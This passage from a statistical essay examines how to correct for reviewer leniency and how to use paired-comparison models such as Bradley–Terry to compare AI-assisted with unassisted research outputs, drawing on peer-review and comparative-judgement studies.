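where *E* is the error variance of one score after leniency cancels. In the ideas study, writing an idea took about ten times as long as reviewing one. At a reliability of 0.3, *E*/*Q* is 2.3 and the formula gives about five reviews per idea. At 0.1, it gives nearly ten.

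Estimates of some of these variances from small pilots are very imprecise. If four reviewers' personal gaps have an estimated variance of 0.25, the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 3.5, even when we know each reviewer's gap exactly. With 20 reviewers, it runs from 0.14 to 0.53. A cautious researcher would plan for a value toward the upper end of the interval.

### Where the adjustment fails

If the reviewers in the opening example had not shared a paper, the 2-point lead could come entirely from quality or entirely from leniency. MacKay and colleagues show that when two groups of reviewers have no outputs in common, we can add any amount to the estimated quality of one group's outputs and subtract the same amount from those reviewers' leniency without changing the fit.

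The NeurIPS model would still produce an answer, because it assumes that everyone's papers come from the same distribution. With all three variances at 1, it would attribute half the 2-point lead to leniency. If each reviewer had scored 20 papers instead of two, it would attribute 91% to leniency, even if AI assistance had caused the whole lead. Calibrating scores before comparing the conditions is therefore risky. Including *D* in the model avoids this mistake, but the data still can't separate *D* from leniency.

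Reviewers were much better linked in a large experiment at another machine-learning conference, ICML 2026. The organisers randomly assigned reviewers to one of two policies on using language models, and 940 papers received at least one review under each policy (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). If each score had an error variance of 1, the average difference between the two groups' scores on those papers would have a standard error of about 0.05, compared with 1.4 if the groups shared only one paper.

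A reviewer's leniency is hard to estimate from only a few reviews. Suppose leniency has a variance of 0.25 and other error has a variance of 1.5. Even if we knew the true quality of four papers, a reviewer's average error on them would estimate leniency with an error variance of 1.5/4, or 0.375. Subtracting the full estimate would add more error than it removed. With these variances, the NeurIPS model would subtract 40% of the estimate, which would reduce the variance due to leniency from 0.25 to 0.15.

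MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors scoring 3,000 items on a 100-point scale, with leniency varying as much as quality. Simple averages needed more than six assessors per item to bring the typical error down to six points, while the additive model needed two or three. But with two assessors per item, each assessor scored 400 items, far more than the one to six papers that *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gives as the usual load at conferences.

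Ding and colleagues consider using information about reviewers from other conferences instead. They warn that calibrated decisions can reveal who reviewed a paper, for example when a paper with a lukewarm review is accepted because its reviewer is known to be strict. Publishing raw and adjusted scores side by side carries a similar risk. Another option is to use only each reviewer's ranking of the outputs, as the Bradley–Terry model in the next section does. This removes the effect of leniency but discards how far apart the reviewer's scores were.

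Assignment is not random when reviewers choose what to review, and they may choose outputs they already like. If everyone scores their own choices a point too high, all the reviewers look equally lenient and the model does not correct the bias. If reviewers chose the unassisted papers but an organiser assigned the AI-assisted ones, the unassisted papers would score a point too high relative to the AI-assisted ones.

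A reviewer's leniency may not be constant. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) simulates reviewers whose leniency matters only when a paper is poorly written. With such reviewers, if AI assistance improves the prose, leniency would affect the unassisted papers more, and a single offset per reviewer could not correct both conditions. Leniency can also drift over time, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes, so reviewers should see the two conditions in mixed order.

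**School differences that look like leniency.** Suppose a theorist scores interpretability papers two points lower than other reviewers do, but agrees with them about theory papers. If they share only interpretability papers, the additive model estimates that the theorist is two points more severe on all papers. When the theorist alone gives a theory paper a 5, the model raises it to 7, although the other reviewers would also have given it a 5. If most of those theory papers are AI-assisted, the correction gives AI-assisted work an advantage that didn't exist. If the shared papers cover both topics equally, the model attributes half the disagreement to a difference in leniency and the rest to error.

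For this reason, Xu and colleagues recommend calibrating individual reviewers only as a supplement to explicit criteria for each research area. They estimate that the average score a paper needs for an even chance of acceptance ranges from 4.9 for chain-of-thought reasoning to 5.8 for activation functions. Adjusting each reviewer's scores can't show whether that gap is justified.

### Correcting for attenuation

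Correcting for attenuation rescales a standardized difference and its standard error by the same factor, so it adds no evidence. At a reliability of 0.36, for example, a difference of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.15 becomes 0.50 with a standard error of 0.25.

The correction also magnifies bias. If 0.10 of the original difference came from reviewers' liking for polished prose, that part becomes 0.17. The correction must also use the reliability that matches the study's design. In the small table near the start, reliability was 0.11 for one score and 0.48 for the average of three reviewers who had scored everything. An observed difference of 0.30 becomes 0.90 with the first figure and 0.43 with the second. If the study compares averages of all three reviewers, 0.43 is the correct result.

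A raw difference in points needs no correction, as explained earlier. Neither does a standardized difference calculated as *D*/√*Q* from a rater model, because *Q* already excludes error. In the example above, correcting 0.50 a second time would inflate it to 0.83.

### What calibration changed in real reviews

Johnson (2008), in *Statistical analysis of the National Institutes of Health peer review system*, fitted a model that adjusted for reviewers' scoring habits and the effect of group discussion on final scores. The adjustment would have changed 25% of the funded proposals. The data covered 18,959 proposals and 14,041 reviewers, according to Fang and Casadevall (2016) in *Erratum for Fang and Casadevall, Research Funding*.

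Adjusting for reviewers may change which papers win without necessarily improving the selection. Ding and colleagues report that John Langford, program chair of ICML 2012, said his team had experimented with normalizing reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful". In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, Su and Su describe ICML's later plan to identify low-quality reviews using a different source of information, authors' rankings of their own papers.

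MacKay and colleagues give the most detailed example, using lightly altered data from a university's internal funding competition. Eleven assessors scored 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal, and the university funded the ten with the highest averages. The additive model would have replaced four of the ten. A version that also weighted scores by the assessors' stated confidence would have replaced five.

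The assessors' estimated leniency ranged from −21 to +15 points on a 100-point scale. An ordinary significance test on the published residuals gives p ≈ 0.006 for differences between assessors, so some of this variation was probably real. But when MacKay and colleagues compared the models with a Bayesian method that penalizes extra parameters, simple averaging did slightly better, and which model did best depended on their prior assumptions.

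The additive model reduced the typical uncertainty in a proposal's value from 14.1 points to 8.4, and weighting by confidence reduced it to 8.0. The remaining uncertainty was still so large that only the top three proposals were reasonably certain to belong in the top ten. MacKay and colleagues suspect that having more than two assessors per proposal would have shown which model was best, and conclude that the panel needed a better design before scoring began.

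## Scoring by paired comparison

One reviewer gives two papers a 7 and a 6, and a harsher reviewer gives the same papers a 5 and a 4. Their scores are two points apart, but both reviewers prefer the first paper. If a study asks only which paper is better, leniency never enters the data. A rater model has to estimate leniency before removing it, whereas a paired comparison removes it by subtraction:

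**(quality of A + leniency + other error) − (quality of B + leniency + other error) = difference in quality + difference in other error**

Paired comparison removes the effect of a reviewer's leniency even if that leniency drifts from day to day, provided the reviewer judges both papers in the same sitting. It also removes differences in how much of the scale reviewers use, because a reviewer who squeezes every score toward the middle still puts the papers in the same order.

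Paired comparison removes differences in reviewers' leniency, but it also removes information about the absolute level of quality. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) points out that two people can have identical preferences even though one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. A study that collects only preferences therefore can't show whether any of the papers are good. It also can't be combined with another such study unless the two have at least one paper in common.

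### Thurstone and Bradley–Terry

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no natural unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He assumed that a person's impression of a specimen varies between occasions, following a normal distribution. The person prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment, so the more often people prefer specimen A to specimen B, the further apart the two must be. In his simplest version, the impressions of all specimens vary independently and by the same amount. If people prefer A 60% of the time, A's quality is then 0.36 standard deviations higher than B's, where the standard deviation is that of the impressions of a single specimen.

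In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that is easier to calculate with, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed for chess in 1929. Each output has a positive strength π, and

**probability that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)**

Equivalently, the log-odds that A wins are log π_A − log π_B. Bradley (1982) reports in *Paired Comparisons* that this model and Thurstone's give very similar results in practice.

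Suppose reviewers compare two AI-assisted outputs, A1 and A2, with two unassisted ones, U1 and U2:

| Pair | AI-assisted output wins | Unassisted output wins |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and U1 | 3 | 2 |
| A1 and U2 | 6 | 1 |
| A2 and U1 | 3 | 8 |
| A2 and U2 | 3 | 2 |

Only the ratios of strengths matter, so we can set U2's strength to 1. A1 beat U2 by 6 to 1, so A1's strength is 6. A2 beat U2 by 3 to 2, so A2's strength is 1.5. A1 also beat U1 by 3 to 2, so U1's strength is 6/1.5, or 4. We can check these strengths against the remaining pair, U1 and A2. The model predicts that U1 beats A2 at odds of 4 to 1.5, or 8 to 3, which exactly matches the actual result.

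Real results rarely fit together so neatly, so the usual method starts with equal strengths and improves them in rounds. An output's new strength is its number of wins divided by the sum, over its opponents, of

**comparisons with that opponent / (own strength + opponent's strength)**

A1 had 5 comparisons with U1 and 7 with U2, and won 9 of the 12. In the first round, its strength becomes 9 / (5/2 + 7/2), or 1.5. The table shows all four strengths after each round, rescaled so that U2 stays at 1.

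| Round | A1 | A2 | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Final | 6.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1 |

Reviewers don't have to compare every pair of outputs. The model only requires that the comparisons link all the outputs, directly or through others. Bradley fits it to 372 comparisons of four versions of a food product, two of which were never compared with each other. Their results against the remaining versions imply that one of the two would beat the other 62% of the time. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that machine-learning applications can involve hundreds of thousands of items with few comparisons each.

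### Adding a term for AI assistance

To estimate the effect of AI assistance, we can split each output's log strength into a part shared by its condition and a remainder *r*. When AI-assisted output *i* meets unassisted output *k*,

**log-odds that *i* wins = *D* + rᵢ − rₖ**

*D* is the advantage of AI assistance. If the outputs are otherwise equal and the AI-assisted one wins 60% of the time, *D* is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.8, which corresponds to win rates of 50% to 69%.

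In the four-output example, the AI-assisted outputs have an average log strength of 1.10 and the unassisted ones 0.69, so *D* is again 0.41. The AI-assisted outputs won only 15 of the 28 comparisons, or 54%. This raw win rate is lower than *D* implies, mainly because reviewers most often compared A2 with U1, the pairing least favorable to AI assistance. Even if they had compared all four pairs equally often, the expected win rate would be 58%, because *D* describes a comparison between otherwise equal outputs and most real comparisons are less even.

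In this example, the standard error of *D* is 0.45 if we care only about these four outputs. The uncertainty is greater if they are a sample of AI-assisted and unassisted work in general. Cattelan and Varin (2010), in *A Model for Correlated Paired Comparison Data*, call it unrealistic to treat comparisons that share an object as independent.

Suppose a study has ten outputs per condition, and their log strengths have a standard deviation of 1 within each condition. The standard error of *D* can't fall below √(2/10), or about 0.45, however many comparisons reviewers make. An analyst who treated 200 comparisons as independent would report a standard error of about 0.14.

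Treating *r* as a random effect for each output solves this problem. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a software package, illustrates the method with fights between lizards. Allowing for unexplained differences between individual lizards gave larger and more realistic standard errors than the original analysis. A cap on appearances, like the limit of ten in TASTE, also helps, but it doesn't make the remaining comparisons independent.

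### Ties and the order of presentation

Suppose reviewers prefer the AI-assisted output in 48 of 100 comparisons and the unassisted output in 32, and call the other 20 ties. The estimated advantage depends on how the analysis treats the ties.

| Treatment of ties | Estimated *D* |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.41 |
| Count each as half a win for both sides | 0.32 |
| Rao–Kupper model: a tie means the difference was too small to notice | 0.34 |
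| Davidson model: ties are most common between equally strong outputs | 0.41 |

Bradley reports that the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models give very similar results in practice, though their estimates of *D* aren't on quite the same scale. Leaving out ties gives the most powerful test of whether there is any difference, but it can make a small difference look important. If 80 of 100 comparisons were ties and the other 20 split 12 to 8, the win rate without ties would be 60%. A study should therefore also report the share of ties.

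Some pairs may produce more ties than either model allows for. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) lets the pattern of ties vary between pairs of chatbots, which reduced the error in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude.

Reviewers may also favor whichever output they see first. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed AI judges' stated preference probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Showing each condition first equally often keeps this bias from favoring either condition, but a strong order effect still pulls the win rate toward 50%. For example, if being first adds 1 to an output's log-odds of winning, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58% even when the order is balanced. Adding a term for order to the model avoids this shrinkage.

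### Random error and opposed schools

Pairing doesn't remove random error. Both models use the amount of noise in a judgment as their unit, so *D* shrinks when reviewers become less reliable, even if the outputs stay the same. This table uses Thurstone's model for two outputs whose quality differs by one point.

| Standard deviation of error in one impression | Better output wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
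| 1 point | 76% | 1.15 |
| 2 points | 64% | 0.57 |
| 3 points | 59% | 0.38 |

This is the same shrinkage that affects ordinary win rates, and more comparisons don't reduce it.

Pairing doesn't settle disagreement between schools either. Suppose one school prefers the AI-assisted output in 80% of pairs and an equally large school prefers it in 20%. Their values of *D* are 1.39 and −1.39, but the pooled estimate is zero. Thurstone thought it was safe to combine a group's judgments unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of a specimen.

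Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper contains a small example in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times.

| Diet | Judge 1: wins out of 10 | Judge 2: wins out of 10 | Pooled: wins out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The pooled results give no sign that the diets differ (p ≈ 0.58). But a test of whether the judges have the same preferences gives a chi-square of about 8.5 with two degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.014). Judge 1 disliked the diet that Judge 2 liked best, and pooling their results almost completely hides this disagreement.

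We can detect such a split by adding each reviewer's personal gap gⱼ to the log-odds, as in the rater model for scores. In the two-schools example, the average advantage would still be zero, but the estimated spread of personal gaps would be large. The R package above can't yet fit random effects for reviewers, so this analysis needs more general software.

If we know which school each reviewer belongs to, we can estimate *D* separately for each school. Otherwise, a mixture model can estimate each school's size and preferences. In any one pair, a member of the first school is four times as likely as a member of the second to pick the AI-assisted output. A reviewer who picks it in eight pairs out of ten produces a result that is 4⁶, or 4,096, times as likely from a member of the first school. Mixture models need several judgments per reviewer because, with only one each, two opposed schools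 would produce the same results as reviewers choosing at random.

Reviewers' characteristics can also explain part of their disagreement. Cattelan models the preferences of 303 students in Vienna among six European universities. The model predicts that 61% of students overall would prefer London to Paris and 28% would prefer Paris, but among management students who know both English and French, the figures are 46% for London and 41% for Paris. A study of alignment research could use each reviewer's specialty in the same way.

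### Preferences that go round in a circle

The Bradley–Terry model ranks all outputs on a single scale by giving each one a strength. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. But reviewers can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of strengths can reproduce that cycle.

One such cycle from one reviewer means little, since someone who tosses a coin for all three pairs will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. A cycle in the majority preferences of many reviewers is more informative. Suppose ten reviewers belong to each of three schools, and every reviewer is perfectly consistent:

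| School | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | A | B | C |
| Interpretability | B | C | A |
| Control | C | A | B |

A beats B by 20 votes to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and C beats A by 20 to 10. Each output wins half its comparisons, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts 15 votes each way in every pair. Bradley describes a test that compares the predicted and actual counts. Here it gives a chi-square of 10 with one degree of freedom (p ≈ 0.002), strong evidence against a single scale.

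In Bradley's experience with food and consumer testing, the model usually fits. When it doesn't, one or more items often have a characteristic that the others lack and that influences comparisons involving them. AI-assisted outputs could cause the same problem if they share a distinctive style. A two-dimensional model can represent such preferences but, as Cattelan notes, doesn't produce a final ranking.

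### Preferences or scores per reviewer-hour

A preference contains less information than a pair of scores, because a 7 against a 6 and a 9 against a 2 both count as one win. The model can partly recover the size of a difference from how consistently reviewers prefer one output, but only if they sometimes disagree. If an output wins all ten of its comparisons with another, its estimated advantage is infinite. A standard correction adds half a win to each side, which makes the estimate log(10.5/0.5), or 3.0, but the ten comparisons still can't show whether the output is slightly or vastly better.

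Bradley gives formulas for how much information is lost by recording a reviewer's preference between two outputs instead of a score for each. When errors are normal and the outputs are close in quality, a preference contains 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the difference between two scores from the same reviewer. The loss is greater if the reviewer could instead score a large batch of outputs, because the reviewer's leniency then cancels across the batch. In that case, preferences provide only about 1/π, or 32%, as much information per output read.

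Preferences can make up for this if they are faster. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, studied 150 English exam essays of about 500 words. Examiners took 3.5 minutes to compare two essays but an estimated 7 minutes to mark one, so they read essays four times as fast when comparing them. Reviewers of research proposals probably spend most of their time reading and understanding the work, so this table assumes that a proposal takes 30 minutes whether it is scored or compared. It counts one score from a large batch as one unit of information.

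| Task | Outputs read per hour | Information per output | Information per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, preferences | 34 | 0.32 | 10.9 |
| Essays, marks | 8.6 | 1 | 8.6 |
| Proposals, preferences | 2 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| Proposals, scores | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

The marking time is a rough estimate from a questionnaire and the essay figures are close, so either method could be better for essays. For proposals, scores have a large advantage if reviewers can give them as carefully as they state preferences.

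That condition may not hold. Many reviewers find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to choose a number, and a direct comparison can separate two outputs that would both get a 3. A reviewer who has read and scored both outputs needs only a few more seconds to record a preference, so a study should usually collect both scores and preferences.

### A ranking loss that counts large gaps more

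Cooper and colleagues faced a related choice when they tested AI judges on their dataset of rated arguments. Comparing the AI's scores directly with the human ones would penalize a judge that ranks arguments well but scores them all too high. Counting wrongly ordered pairs avoids this problem, but it penalizes swapping two nearly equal arguments as much as swapping a brilliant one and a terrible one.

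Their compromise uses the order in which the AI judge ranks two critiques and the size of the gap between the human's scores. If a human scores two critiques of the same position 0.45 and 0.43, the AI judge gets a loss of 0.02 for preferring the second, 0.01 for scoring them equally, and 0 for preferring the first. The team averages the losses over all pairs of critiques of each position, then over positions.

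Suppose a human scores three critiques 0.90, 0.45 and 0.43, and two AI judges each get one pair in the wrong order:

| AI judge's mistake | Pairs in the wrong order | Gap-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps 0.45 and 0.43 | 33% | 0.02/3 = 0.007 |
| Swaps 0.90 and 0.45 | 33% | 0.45/3 = 0.150 |

Cooper and colleagues argue that disagreeing with the human ranking of a close pair matters less and is less likely to be a mistake, because small differences in human scores may be mostly noise. TASTE discards close pairs for a similar reason, whereas this loss keeps them but gives them little weight. On 856 pairs of critiques, GPT-5 had a loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers.

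The method ignores the size of the gap between the AI judge's scores, so a judge that scores the two critiques 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same loss as one that scores them 0.46 and 0.44. It also can't use positions with only one critique. And because the human's scale determines the weights, a rater who uses the full scale influences the result more than one who stays near the middle.

The same weighting could apply to a comparison of AI-assisted and unassisted work, but it would amount to comparing means. If AI-assisted outputs win three pairs by 1 point each and lose a fourth by 3 points, their win rate is 75%, but their total winning margin minus their losing margin is zero, as is the difference in average scores.

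### The dispute over comparative judgement

Educational researchers call these methods comparative judgement and have tested them on exam scripts. Examiners repeatedly choose the better of two scripts, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners.

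They used an adaptive method, which pairs scripts that earlier results suggest are similar in quality. This seems efficient, because the result of comparing a very strong script with a very weak one is predictable. But in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can greatly inflate the reported reliability, giving values above 0.8 even for random data, where the true reliability is zero.

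Early luck is a likely reason. Suppose all the scripts are equally good. Some win their first few comparisons by chance, and the algorithm then pairs them with other early winners. A script that wins half of these later comparisons keeps its high estimate, because it rarely meets the early losers that would have beaten it half the time. The usual statistic, scale separation reliability, is

**1 − (average squared standard error / variance of the estimated scores)**

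If the estimates have a variance of 4 and an average squared standard error of 0.4, the reported reliability is 0.90. More comparisons reduce the standard errors, but adaptive pairing preserves much of the spread in the estimates that arose by chance, so the reported reliability can rise while the ranking remains meaningless.

Benton and Gallacher studied essays that separate groups of examiners had judged using adaptive and random pairs. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.72 with random pairing. Yet the adaptive scores were slightly worse than the random ones at predicting the students' other English results, when they should have been better if they were really so much more reliable.

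Supporters of the adaptive method have accepted part of this criticism. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* acknowledges that the adaptive part of the algorithm has a problem under certain conditions, and compares it to the early flaws of other important inventions. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* also acknowledges Bramley's simulations but tells users of its software that they can be reassured, a conclusion in which the company has an obvious interest.

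Both the adaptive and the random comparisons predicted students' other results better than a single examiner's marks did, so the inflated figures don't show that comparative judgement itself is unreliable. However, part of this advantage could come from having more judgements, since each essay was compared 13 or 14 times.

Benton and Gallacher tested this by rebuilding the random comparisons from ordinary marks. For each pair of essays an examiner had compared, Benton and Gallacher looked up the marks that one of 17 other examiners had given the same two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. Scores from these artificial comparisons predicted the students' other results about as well as scores from the real ones. Adjusting single marks for how each examiner used the scale also eliminated the advantage of the adaptive method and almost half the advantage of random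 pairing. They conclude that comparative judgement works well because it collects many quick judgements and adjusts for differences between examiners, rather than because people judge essays better by comparing them.

Researchers can avoid the inflated statistic by choosing pairs in advance or at random. They can also use split-halves reliability, the other widely used measure according to Kinnear, Jones and Davies in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. It correlates scores from two halves of the panel, much like the earlier reliability estimates for research ideas. To measure noise in a study of alignment research, reviewers should be divided at random. Dividing them by school would show how much the ranking depends on which school the reviewers come from.
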